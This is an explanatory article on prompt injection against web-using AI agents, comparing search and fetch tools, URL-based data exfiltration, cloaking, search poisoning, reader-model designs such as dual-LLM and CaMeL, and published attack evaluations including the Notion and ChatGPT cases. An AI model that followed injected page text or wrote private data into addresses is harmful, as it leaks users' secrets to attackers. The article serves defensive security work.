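# Separating search from page reading in AI agents, and how the split limits risk

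## How an AI agent searches the web and reads pages

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to work on a task in several steps. Agents that use the web often have two tools for it. A search tool takes a text query and returns a list of results from an index, a catalogue of pages that a search company has compiled in advance, without contacting the sites listed. A fetch tool takes a web address and returns the text of that page. With both, an agent can answer questions about events more recent than its training data. But the tools also expose the agent to text written by strangers, and they can leak the user's private data. Designers try to limit such leaks by giving the tools different permissions, chiefly by restricting which addresses the fetch tool will open.

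### Tool calls

A language model produces text. It cannot open a network connection or read a file, and it acts on the world only through tool calls. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, states: "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer first tells the model each tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it takes. When a tool would help, the model writes a request in a fixed format, with the tool's name and inputs filled in. Ordinary software reads the request, carries out the operation and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then makes another request or answers the user.

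Most tools run in the developer's own program, which receives the model's request, does the work and sends back the result. Web search and web fetch run on Anthropic's servers, where one question from a user may trigger several searches before the developer's program receives anything. In both cases, the model receives the tool's description and the result of the call, but never the code that runs the tool. Whoever controls that code decides which requests to carry out.

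The results of searches and page reads go into the model's context window, a single long document of limited size. Text from an unknown website sits there alongside the user's question and the model's earlier requests.

### One question, two calls

Suppose a user asks an agent what a regulator decided about a merger between two companies. The decision came after the model's training ended, so the model writes a request to the search tool. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes a version in which the model fills in one field, `query`, perhaps with the companies' names and "merger decision". The servers run the search and return a list of results.

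Each search result has four fields. `url` is the page's address, `title` is its title, and `page_age` is the date the site last updated it. `encrypted_content` contains encrypted content from the search result. The developer's program must send it back unaltered in later turns so that Anthropic's servers can decrypt it and restore the result to the model's context. A search can therefore bring in excerpts (short passages of the listed pages) as well as titles and addresses.

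Sometimes the search results are enough. In Anthropic's example, a user asks when Claude Shannon was born, the model searches for "claude shannon birth date", and a Wikipedia result contains the answer, so the model doesn't call the fetch tool. The merger question is harder. The results might include two news reports, a law firm's commentary and the regulator's own notice, and the excerpts might show that the regulator approved the deal with conditions but not what the conditions were.

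The model then picks the regulator's notice and sends a second request, to the fetch tool, with the address in a field named `url`. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* says the result includes `url`, `content` (the text of the page as a document) and `retrieved_at` (the time the software obtained it). The tool also handles PDF files. If the site is down or the address is longer than 250 characters, the model receives an error code instead of the page and continues from there. In this case the fetch succeeds, and the model reads the conditions and answers.

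The model makes most of the choices in this sequence, including whether to search, which words to use and which result to open. If the user had pasted the address of the notice, the model could have skipped the search. The developer can limit the number of calls to each tool and restrict each tool to a list of approved domains.

### Why the tools were separate to begin with

Searching and reading are split for a practical reason, which is that pages can be much longer than a list of ten results. The developer pays for every token (a fragment of a word) that the model reads, and Anthropic estimates that an average page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF about 125,000. If a search tool returned the full text of all ten results, the model would have to read ten pages to use one. With two tools, it can look over the titles before choosing which pages to read.

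Shilkov (2025), in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, inspected the running behaviour of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and found an especially lean form of this. Its search tool kept only the title and address of each result. Its fetch tool required a question along with the address, and a smaller, faster model read the page and passed on only its answer. Shilkov guessed that the design was mostly meant to save cost and space, since a full page of 10 to 100 kilobytes would crowd out the code the main model was working on. He thought it also gave some resistance to hostile pages. He labelled all of this speculation, and the behaviour he recorded would fit either motive.

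An older system, described in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), separated search from page reading without data theft in mind. The team trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 model to answer long questions using a text-only web browser, which the model controlled by issuing commands. One command sent a query to Microsoft's Bing search engine and displayed the results, and another followed a link. The rest let the model scroll, find a phrase, quote a passage as a reference, go back or stop. A search went to Bing's programming interface, while a click on a link started a script that downloaded the page and stripped it down to text. The team built on a search engine because people already use one well and a model could learn by imitating them. They therefore collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser.

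Nakano and colleagues focused on the risk that a model with live web access could change things on the web. A model that could use web forms might, for example, edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. They judged this risk very low because their software let the model only send queries to Bing and follow links that already existed on the web. They also said the burden of proof for live web access should rise as models became more capable. Their model had no access to a user's mailbox or files, so it could not leak them.

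The software also numbered the links on each page, and the model chose one by giving its number, so it never typed a web address. With current fetch tools, the model writes out the full address and can therefore put other information in it.

### The address as a message

When a browser or an agent's software opens a web address, it contacts the server that the domain name points to and sends the rest of the address, which the server needs to identify the requested page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request, and gives the example of an address at `attacker.example/collect?data=` with something private after the equals sign. Whoever runs that site can read the private part in the log, even if the page that comes back is blank or an error message. An agent may make such a request in the background,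 for instance to load an image, so the user may not see anything happen.

Encryption does not prevent this. Miessler (2015) explained to web developers in *Never Send Sensitive Information in the URL, Even Over HTTPS* that HTTPS encrypts the address in transit, but the server still receives it and often logs it. HTTPS therefore protects against an eavesdropper but not against an attacker who owns the server, which is the risk for agents. Anthropic similarly warns users of its fetch tool that a website's publisher may keep any parameters Claude passes in an address, even if Anthropic has agreed not to retain the customer's data.

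Fetching a page can also send information, because an agent can write data into the address it requests. This is harmless while an honest agent has no reason to include a client's secrets, but it becomes a risk when someone else gives the agent a reason to do so.

### Prompt injection, exfiltration and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection is the planting of text in material that a model reads, so that the model treats the text as an instruction. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) recalls coining the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. *The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of prompt injection attacks on tool-using agents, traces the similar weakness in language models to their lack of a built-in separation between instructions and data.

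An AI agent receives the user's request and the words of a web page as one continuous text, and nothing in that text reliably shows whose instructions the agent should follow.

Someone can attack a model without talking to it by placing instructions in data that an application is likely to retrieve. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) named this indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They wrote that until then, people had usually assumed that the user typed the attack. They showed that retrieved text could control whether and how an application called its other tools.

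Exfiltration means sending private data out of the agent to someone who should not have it. An injected instruction can cause this when the agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward.

Suppose the user who asks the merger question is a lawyer for one of the companies, and her agent can also read her case files. The search returns a commentary on an attacker's site, and the agent opens it. Text too small for a person to notice tells AI systems to fetch another address on the same site and to include in that address the lowest price the client would accept. The model takes the price from the files, writes it into the address and calls the fetch tool. The attacker reads the price in the server log, while the lawyer still gets a good summary of the regulator's decision.

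The theft fails if the agent has no access to the case files, never opens the commentary containing the instruction, or uses a fetch tool that refuses the completed address. Willison listed seventeen cases of this kind in commercial products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, and noted that the vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. That is generally the least disruptive condition to remove, since an agent that can read neither the web nor the user's files is not much use for research.

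Models have become harder to fool since then. In August 2026 Anthropic published an evaluation, commissioned from an outside firm, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in Claude Code's "auto mode", which screens the agent's actions instead of constantly asking the user for approval. Willison said he would love to believe the problem was solved, but he asked for more independent confirmation and described an attack using a malicious software package that he did not see how the mode could stop. The result is good evidence about the attacks tested but weaker evidence about new ones an attacker might invent, which is the reason to have a limit that holds even after the model has been fooled.

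### Separate names and separate permissions

The lawyer's agent had separate search and fetch tools, but the theft still succeeded. Separating the tools limits risk only if software outside the model enforces different permissions for each. Instructing the model never to put private data in a web address isn't enough, because it relies on the same model the attacker has just misled.

In September 2025, Abi Raghuram reported a flaw in the newly released agents of Notion, a note-taking and document service, and Willison described how it worked. A PDF with hidden white text led the agent to collect client names and revenue figures, put them into a web address on the attacker's domain, and pass that address to a tool called "search". Because the tool accepted addresses as well as queries, it also worked as a fetch tool, so removing every tool called "fetch" would not have fixed the flaw. As a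 short-term fix, Willison suggested stopping the search tool from accepting addresses.

The protection therefore depends on which inputs the software accepts and which servers it contacts as a result. WebGPT had such a limit almost by accident. Its link command took a number, and the software treated any text outside its short list of commands as an invalid action. When Anthropic released its fetch tool in 2025, Willison liked the idea that the software around the model could enforce which addresses the model could open, though he found the actual rule looser than he had hoped. The rule allows only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation from an approved source. A later edition of the documentation, Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具* (Chinese for "web fetch tool"), lists the error code for a breach as `url_not_in_prior_context`. A hijacked model can still write the attacker's address into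 a request, but the software returns that code and does not fetch the page.

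## What search results and full pages can each do to the model

Limits on the fetch tool restrict what the model can send out, but by the time the software refuses an attacker's address, the model has already read the attacker's text. The risk from incoming text depends on how much text by strangers reaches the model and who chose it. A search result is safer than a full page in this respect, but an attacker can use either.

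### From titles to whole pages

A search tool may return only page titles and addresses, or it may also include either a short excerpt or long extracts from each page. The table compares these three designs with reading the full page.

| What the model receives | Who picks the pages | What an attacker must control | Room for instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles and addresses | The search engine | A place in the results, and the page's title or address | A few words per result |
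| Short excerpts | The search engine, which also picks the passage | A place in the results, and the page's description or the quoted passage | A sentence or two per result |
| Long extracts in search results | The search engine | A place in the results, and part of the body text | Several paragraphs from every listed site |
| Full pages | The model or the user | Any text on a page that the agent opens | Thousands of words, some of them invisible to people |

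Claude Code's search returns only page titles and addresses. An attacker writes both for their own page and could put a short command in either, though the page would still have to rank for the user's query. The title is probably more useful for persuading the model to open the page, which would give the attacker the whole body text to work with.

Excerpts let an attacker show the model a sentence or two even if it never opens the page. A search engine may take the excerpt from a description that the page's author wrote into its code, which visitors never see. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested such descriptions in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* They asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and used software to insert fabricated entries into real Google results. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended the attacker's product.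 When only the excerpt carried the false claim and the page text was neutral, attacks succeeded in 1.2% of cases on average.

That is a low rate, and *The Framing Gap* reports a similar result for theft. Its team planted plainly worded instructions in search results and got no leaks in 20 trials on each of three models. But even a short excerpt can carry an injection. The software adds it to the same context window as everything else, and an attacker needs only one sentence to name an address and ask the model to open it. It is therefore a mistake to treat search results as trusted text.

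When search results include long extracts, the model reads untrusted text from pages it never chose to open. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a search returned up to ten results, most of them with text from the page itself. Long extracts make a second call unnecessary, but they also let an attacker reach the model just by getting a page into the results, without a title that tempts the model to open it. Separate search and fetch tools then do little to keep malicious text from reaching the model, although the search tool still doesn't contact the listed sites.

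A full page gives an attacker the most room to place instructions, because the text that reaches the model can include comments in the page's code, elements that the browser doesn't display, and zero-width characters. The attacker doesn't need to own the page. *HackedGPT*, a 2025 report by the security company Tenable, describes instructions left in the comment section of a blog. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to summarise the blog, SearchGPT, the separate model it used for opening pages, followed them. A list of approved domains does not help much if strangers can post on the approved sites.

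Hidden text can mislead a model without giving it a command. Chen and colleagues hid the same false recommendation in the same places, phrased either as an instruction to the agent or as a statement of fact. On Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the instruction succeeded in 2.3% of cases and the statement of fact in 18.2%.

### Search poisoning

Search poisoning means planting or altering pages so that they appear in the results for queries the attacker is targeting. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 34 studies, sorts attackers by what they control. Most studies assume an attacker who can publish pages but can't see the user's queries or set the ranking. Some attackers can edit pages that agents already retrieve often, such as forum threads. Others control a slot in the result list, through an advertisement or a compromised search service.

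Editing an existing page may be the easiest of these, because the page already ranks well. The survey describes WARP, an attack that changed about 13 words on one popular page of user comments. Three open-source research agents retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of their reports. The attackers didn't know the queries or the model. A filter against new or obscure domains would not have stopped the attack, and 13 words are few enough to fit in a search excerpt.

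A page in the search results doesn't have to come first to influence the model. Chen and colleagues moved their fabricated entries up and down the list shown to Gemini 3 Flash and found no significant effect. The number of different sources that agreed did matter. With one fake source, that form of attack succeeded 39% of the time, with two 55%, and with three 77%. Repeating a single source made almost no difference. Across all 13 models, three fake sources that agreed succeeded in 24.8% of cases, and three that also cited one another in 37.2%. The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4% of all attacks. These rates assume that the attacker has already got into the results, which in practice takes some effort.

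Ordinary search results contain unreliable websites even when no attacker is involved. *SafeSearch* (2025) found them often enough to matter, and showed that search results could make an agent's answers less safe. When its team inserted one unreliable site into real results, the most vulnerable set-up failed in 90.5% of cases, according to Luo and colleagues.

Many of these attacks contain no instructions. Luo and colleagues built one that only introduces an invented measure of quality on which the attacker's product does well. In 3,520 simulated research runs, it made that product the top pick in 16% to 28% of reports, while plain prompt injection on the same budget had almost no effect. Software that looks for hidden commands did not flag it. Labelling claims by their origin did not harm the reports and worked better, until the attackers spread the same material over several sites.

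Separating search from page reading and limiting which addresses the agent may open both do little against this kind of manipulation, because the damage is in the answer itself. To steal data, an attacker must get the model to send a request as well as mislead it, and software can check that request before it leaves. Search poisoning helps with theft mainly by leading the agent to a hostile page.

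### Cloaking

A site can also show an agent a different page from the one people see. Search engines had to deal with this practice, called cloaking, long before AI agents existed. *A Whole New World* (2025) lists the usual ways for a site to tell its visitors apart. The site can check the user agent (text a program sends to identify itself), the network address the request came from, and whether the visitor runs the page's scripts, which some automated programs don't.

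Websites can easily spot agents. ChatGPT usually identifies itself as "ChatGPT-User" when it opens a page, and Claude's fetch tool includes "Claude-User" in its user agent. Websites can recognize agents that operate a full browser by how they type, scroll and move the mouse, and *FP-Agent* (2026) found that existing ones, in their standard form, take no active steps to avoid detection.

Tenable used cloaking to get a hostile page into search results. ChatGPT's search partly relies on Microsoft's Bing, which the researchers expected would be unlikely to index a page containing only an injection. They therefore built ordinary pages on obscure topics and showed the injection only to SearchGPT. A user only had to ask ChatGPT about one of those topics to trigger the attack. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a July 2026 attack on Claude in which the site likewise showed its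 hostile text only to visitors identifying themselves as "Claude-User".

Cloaking defeats the most natural check on a strange claim. If a user clicks on the agent's citation, the site shows a harmless page. Luo and colleagues make this point, and also report that none of their 34 studies examined cloaking against research agents specifically. There is evidence that cloaking works, but little about how often anyone uses it.

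Search makes it harder for a site's operator to target a particular agent. An excerpt comes from an index, so the operator had to choose what to show when the search company's crawler (the program that collects pages) visited, perhaps days earlier, without knowing which user or agent would read the result. A fetch tool that contacts the live site gives the operator a chance to recognise the agent and choose the page accordingly. Search has less of an advantage if the crawler is also recognisable, and Tenable found that OpenAI's own crawler identifies itself by name. A clean excerpt also doesn't prove that the page behind it is clean, since the operator may have kept the hostile version for the agent.

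### A separate model to read the page

If designers can't keep hostile text out, they can try to keep it away from the model that has access to private data and tools. They can have a second model read the page and pass on only an answer.

Claude Code's fetch tool, which uses a small reading model, is a loose version of this. The software checks the domain against a blocklist, downloads the page, converts it to plain text and cuts it off at 100 kilobytes. The small model, which was Claude Haiku 3.5 when Shilkov looked, is instructed to answer the main model's question only from the page and to quote no more than 125 characters at a time. Shilkov argues in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* that an attacker has to fool the small model and then the main one through a paraphrase. He did not think this would stop every attack. The small model's answer is free text, so it can still contain an instruction.

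*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) had already proposed a stricter arrangement. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools, and the designer assumes that it could start behaving maliciously at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between the two models.

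In the earlier example, a lawyer wants to know the conditions of a merger. The privileged model sends the controller a request to fetch the regulator's notice. The controller stores the page under the label `$VAR1` and confirms to the model only that the page has arrived. The privileged model then requests that the quarantined model list the conditions in `$VAR1`. The controller runs that request, stores the answer as `$VAR2`, and confirms that it is ready. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to display `$VAR2`. The lawyer reads the conditions, but the privileged model has handled only labels. If the page contains an instruction to send out her client's lowest price, it reaches the quarantined model, which has neither the price nor any means of sending it.

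Willison allowed one exception. The quarantined model's answer may go to the privileged model if software can verify that it is harmless, for instance because it is one item from a fixed list of categories. In a later post, Willison described a design in which a helper model answers only yes or no when asked whether a file is relevant. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that remember things between requests, requires its reader to reply in a set format. A format helps only to the extent that its fields are narrow, because an attacker can use any field that accepts a free sentence.

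Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and unpleasant to use. It is especially awkward for research. Someone looking into a merger reads one document to find out what to look up next, but a privileged model that receives only labels can't use a document's contents to choose the next search. Luo and colleagues list this as a known weakness of designs that fix the plan before reading anything.

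The dual-model design also had a security flaw, which Google DeepMind researchers pointed out when they presented its successor, CaMeL. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the flaw with their example. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model draws up a sensible plan without reading the notes. But the quarantined model has to extract the address from them, and an instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows every step of the plan as intended but sends the document to the attacker.

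*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes the difference in terms of control flow (which steps run) and data flow (which values pass through them). Willison's design protects only the control flow, while CaMeL protects both. CaMeL's privileged model writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, and a custom interpreter runs it one step at a time. The interpreter tags each value with its source and who may read it, and tracks which other values it was derived from. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. If, for example, the email policy allows only trusted recipients, an unfamiliar address taken from the notes fails the check, and the interpreter prompts the user before sending anything.

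In the lawyer's case, a similar policy could forbid any request that would send material from the case files to an outside site. The policy would hold however persuasive the hostile page was, because the interpreter doesn't read the page for meaning. But somebody has to write these policies and keep them up to date, and users who must approve too many exceptions start approving everything. *The LLMbda Calculus* adds that systems of this type often relax their own guarantee to stay usable, and that reviewers should examine those relaxations.

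Later work keeps the same basic design. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses agents in which a planner fixes the tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted text, and a monitor allows or denies each call. Optionally, another program strips instructions from the incoming text. *The Framing Gap* tested a simple split between a planner and a reader and recorded no leaks, which follows from the design because the reader under attack never held the secret. The more useful finding is that the agent still did 90% of its ordinary work, though the tasks were simple and needed only a single decision.

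### How ChatGPT's separate reader passed on instructions

ChatGPT had a separate reader in 2025, and its failure shows why Willison was so strict about what the reader may send back. Tenable inferred from experiments that ChatGPT handed page reading to SearchGPT, which could not see the user's memories (facts that ChatGPT keeps from one conversation to the next). In one test, SearchGPT's replies contained no emojis even though the user had a stored preference for them. SearchGPT was easy to manipulate with injected instructions, but it had no private data to leak.

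ChatGPT, however, received SearchGPT's answer as ordinary text. The researchers planted an instruction that made SearchGPT end its answer with a second instruction, meant for ChatGPT. When the user sent the next message, ChatGPT reread the conversation and followed the second instruction, which appeared to be part of its own earlier reply. A fault in how the website displayed code blocks let the researchers hide this text from the user. They also got ChatGPT to save an instruction as a memory, so that it would affect later conversations.

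OpenAI had isolated the reader from the user's data, but nothing effective stopped the reader's output from acting as instructions. Willison had described this danger in 2023 when he warned against feeding one model's output into another. The same attack is possible in principle through Claude Code's fetch tool, although paraphrasing and the limit on quotations make it harder.

Tenable did most of this work on GPT-4o and confirmed that several of the attacks still worked on GPT-5. The company worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws. Tenable's separate advisory on the memory attack, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, listed that flaw as unpatched at the time of publication.

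### Whether models now resist injection well enough

Much of this protection would be unnecessary if models ignored instructions on web pages, and recent models come close to doing so in tests. The most favourable evidence so far is an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, and described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times against Claude in auto mode. No attack succeeded, with success defined as serious harm such as the theft of sensitive data or financial fraud.

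Auto mode screens the agent's actions and also scans the results of tool calls for likely injections. Even without auto mode, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's Codex programming agent, succeeded 5.83% of the time with automatic review and 19.03% with full access.

Independent researchers have found something similar for crude attacks. Hidden instructions succeeded in only 0.3% of cases across the 13 models that Chen and colleagues tested, and plain injection had almost no effect in the simulations by Luo and colleagues. But both teams measured whether an agent recommended a product, not whether it gave away private data.

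The Trajectory Labs result is weaker than the figure of 720 attempts suggests, because those attempts were ten runs each of only 72 scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, no successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 4%. The testers had also tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models in the results, whereas a real attacker can tune an attack against the model they are targeting.

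Such tuning can greatly raise an attack's success rate. *The Framing Gap* tested GPT-4o, now an old model, by giving it a fake secret and telling it not to send the secret anywhere except one trusted host. The model resisted all ten types of plainly worded attack. The researchers then reworded the same request so that sending the secret looked like a routine technical step. The leak rate rose from 0% to 100% on the two strongest wordings, and was 40% across the whole set. Five paraphrases of one successful wording had leak rates ranging from 0% to 100%. At those rates, an attacker who tried three of them would have about a 96% chance that at least one worked.

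In the same study, the team wrote 13 new pages using fresh pretexts, and none of them worked in 130 trials. The ChatGPT product resisted all 48 valid attempts, and the researchers could not determine why. The study therefore does not show that current models leak at anything like GPT-4o's rate, but it does show that a model can leak nothing with one set of wordings and still fail completely with another. Telling GPT-4o not to reveal the secret "in any form" cut its leak rate to zero, but the rate rose back to 48.8% under a policy that named specific behaviours without that phrase.

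OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the most effective attacks on its products to social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use on people. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such attack, an ordinary-looking office email that worked half the time in testing. A filter has trouble with such a message because it must decide whether the message is deceptive, often without the necessary context. OpenAI says most attacks of this type fail because its models refuse, but it still recommends designing the system to limit the damage from a successful attack.

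Within three weeks of Willison's request for independent confirmation, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that he could get Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to execute harmful code from a file it had downloaded. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* notes that his samples were small, with three or four successes in five runs depending on the version. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) later accepted a reader's objection that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from a website. Rehberger's result therefore doesn't contradict the figure from Trajectory Labs, but it shows that an agent can resist injected instructions and still do what an attacker wants.

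Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk. In a separate exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the part of auto mode that checks actions missed 12% of a set of attacks built to defeat it, and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

Better resistance makes the other limits less likely to be needed but doesn't replace them, because an attacker can show the same text to many agents. At the 0.09% success rate that Trajectory Labs measured without auto mode, a hostile page that reached a million agents would succeed about 900 times. A fetch tool that refused the attacker's address would still block those 900 requests.

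## What a search query and a page request can each send out

A hijacked model can pass private data to an attacker only by sending it somewhere the attacker can read it. The search tool and the fetch tool send the model's words to different places, and the case for giving them different permissions depends on that difference. The argument has four steps:

1. Instructions planted in pages and documents sometimes succeed.
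2. A page request delivers its address to whoever runs the site.
3. A search query goes to the search provider, which the attacker does not run.
4. So a model that can search but cannot choose addresses freely has lost its direct route to the attacker.

The step about the search provider is the weakest, because the provider still reads the query and some tools that developers call "search" will open a web address if the model enters one.

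### Injected instructions sometimes succeed

Recent models resist nearly all injections in tests, but an attacker may need only one to succeed. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely models differ in their resistance. The test agent had access to a company knowledge base containing a secret about a "Project Alpha", and to a tool that retrieved text from websites. A user asked it to summarise a blog post. The post contained instructions, in white text on a white background, to look up the secret, write it into a web address on the researchers' server and open that address.

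The team took 89 templates for persuading a model to disobey, some of them public since 2023, and tested 12 versions of each, for a total of 1,068 attacks per model. One version was the plain text, and the others reworded it, translated it into Hindi, encoded it or disguised it with invisible characters. The success rate ranged from 72.4% for xAI's Grok 4 to 0% for six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano. The plain version worked best on average. The researchers found no clear relation between a model's size and its resistance. Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model leaked in 28.3% of attacks, and its 32-billion-parameter model in 8.2%.

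The researchers tried each version only once per model. Models can respond differently to the same text, so an attacker who kept trying would probably succeed more often than these rates. On the other hand, the agent had no safeguards beyond the model's own training, and the researchers sent it straight to the hostile page instead of making it find the page through a search. Every model they tested dates from October 2025 or earlier. A score of 0% applies only to these templates. Claude Sonnet 4 leaked the client data in the Notion case.

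The paper's title refers to web search tools, but the experiment used a fetch tool, which takes an address and loads the page. A search tool would have sent the completed address to a search company as text, and the researchers' server would have received nothing. The results are therefore evidence about the danger of unrestricted page requests.

### How much an address can carry

When an agent requests a page, whoever runs the site receives the whole address except anything after a `#` sign, which browsers do not send. How much a model can send out this way depends on how much it can fit into the address.

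Identifying one of *N* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *N* bits of information, so a choice between two takes one bit. An address can contain capital and small letters, digits, hyphens and underscores without special encoding, which makes 64 characters. Since log₂ 64 = 6, each character that the model writes freely can carry about 6 bits, and *n* characters can carry about 6*n* bits.

The lawyer's agent has access to the lowest price her client would accept. If that price is a whole number of dollars below one billion, stating it takes about 30 bits, which fit in five characters at six bits each. Anthropic's fetch tool accepts addresses of up to 250 characters. If the attacker's domain and path use 30 of them, the other 220 can carry 1,320 bits, or about two sentences of ordinary text, in each request.

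A limit on length therefore does little to protect a short secret. Stopping the model from composing the address helps far more. If the software offers 16 fixed addresses, the model can convey at most 4 bits by choosing one, and only to someone who can see which one it opened.

### The search provider still reads the query

Suppose the hijacked model puts the client's price into a search query instead. The search company receives the price. The attacker's page may appear in the results, but the search tool doesn't contact that page, so the attacker's server receives no request to log.

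That protects the lawyer from this attacker, but not from the search company or anyone who can read its records. Even without an attack, a few queries from her agent about the two companies, their regulator and a price range would reveal what she is working on.

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of leak with agents that nobody had hijacked. Most of its 1,001 research tasks alternate between a company's internal documents and public web pages, so the agent often needs a private fact to know what to look for next. A second model then read only the agent's web queries, in order, and tried to work out the company's secrets. In one example, the agent searches twice for the growth in online traffic at a company called Lee's Market in 2020, then uses the answer, 15%, in a search on another subject. No single query reveals the fact, but an observer who reads all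 three can infer it.

With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks. Warning the model about revealing queries reduced the rate to 25.5%, mainly because the model searched less. Training it only to do the tasks better raised the rate to 51.8%, in part because it learned to search more. Adding a penalty for revealing queries to the training brought the rate down to 6.5%, and the model still solved 58.1% of the tasks, up from 48.7% before any training. It had learned to leave out details such as the company's name, which appeared in 16.8% of its queries, down from 42.9% before training.

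These rates come from a deliberately harsh test. The observer saw every query for a task, in order, with no other users' queries mixed in, and the researchers designed the tasks to tempt the agent into using private facts. The models tested were small or open, so the rates for leading commercial agents could be higher or lower. Changing the observer also changed the rate. For the untrained model on the same 100 tasks, the usual observer found leaks in 38.3% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 found them in 52.0%.

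A query can also travel beyond the search company. Google's Search Console shows site owners the search terms that led to their sites, according to Google's *Performance report (Search results)*. In autumn 2025, two consultants, Jason Packer and Slobodan Manić, found what looked like whole ChatGPT prompts in such a list. Packer counted about 200, some very personal, according to heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console*. Each entry began with a ChatGPT address. Most likely, a fault made ChatGPT search for the user's entire message with that address in front, and Google then showed the message to owners of sites that ranked for words in the address. OpenAI did not confirm this account but said it had fixed an error that affected a small number of queries.

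In principle, an attacker could use the same route on purpose by publishing a page that ranks for a very rare word, having the hijacked model search for that word together with the private data, and waiting for the query to appear in Search Console. However, Google's privacy filter should hide the query, because it would come from only one hijacked agent. Google's *A deep dive into Search Console performance data filtering and limits* (2022) states that site owners do not see a query unless more than a few dozen users issue it over two to three months.

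The filter does not seem to catch everything, since the ChatGPT prompts got through. Search Engine Journal's *The AI Conversations Leaking Into Your Search Console* describes one site owner's records up to August 2026, in which the complete instructions for several automated agents appear as queries. In the same records, Google hid the query for 57.7% of the site's appearances in search results over 59 days. An attacker could hardly rely on this route, but a company with secrets shouldn't treat its agents' queries as private.

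### When a search tool opens addresses

Sending a query to a search company protects against theft only if the search tool does nothing else with it. Notion's did.

Abi Raghuram reported the flaw in Notion's agents within about a day of their release in September 2025. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) describes the demonstration, in which the user uploads a PDF disguised as a customer feedback report and asks the agent to summarise it. The PDF contains a hidden instruction, written to look like an internal work instruction, to add the client names and revenue figures to the address of a server. The server is the attacker's, but the hidden text describes it as one of the company's internal systems.

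The hidden text then instructed the agent to submit the completed address as a web query to Notion's search tool, `functions.search`. The tool opened the address, and the attacker's server received the client list. Every part of the system worked as designed, including the search tool, which was meant to be able to open addresses. In *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft*, Schneier (2025) remarked that combining the three abilities in the lethal trifecta is basically the point of AI agents.

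In *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*, Willison suggested removing the search tool's support for addresses as a short-term fix. The hijacked agent could still have submitted the same string, but the software would have searched for it as text or refused it. Refusing is safer, because a search company that received the string might use it to discover new pages and send its own crawler to the address. But a check for addresses can miss unusual spellings, so the developer should also remove the search tool's code for opening pages, which would keep the tool from opening any address the check misses.

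Notion responded on 22 September with other measures. It improved its detection of hidden instructions, including those in attachments, and let administrators switch off web access entirely. It also began asking users to approve any suspicious or model-generated link before an agent opened it. Notion's *Custom Agents security features* now gives a clearer rule, under which an agent pauses and asks for confirmation if it generates an address that was not in the user's original prompt.

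The approval rule would have interrupted Raghuram's attack because the address containing the client list was not in the user's prompt. The attack could then succeed only if the user approved the address, which had been written to look like an internal system. Detection gives less assurance because the detector is also a model that reads hostile text. PromptArmor, a security company that later got data out of Notion's AI by a route other than search, points out that an injection can cause the model that scans uploaded files to classify a document as safe. Notion also recommends larger models for sensitive work, saying they tend to resist injection better, but Rall and colleagues did not find that pattern. Notion compares its protections to email phishing filters and says no system offers perfect protection.

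### Taking the choice of address away from the model

If the search tool only searches, and the fetch tool refuses any address that the model has made up, a hijacked model has no direct way to send data to the attacker. A designer can restrict the fetch tool to addresses given in the conversation, to addresses in a public index, or to stored copies of pages. None of these restrictions gives complete protection. Willison, in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, describes a flaw that Ayush Paul found in Anthropic's version of the first restriction.

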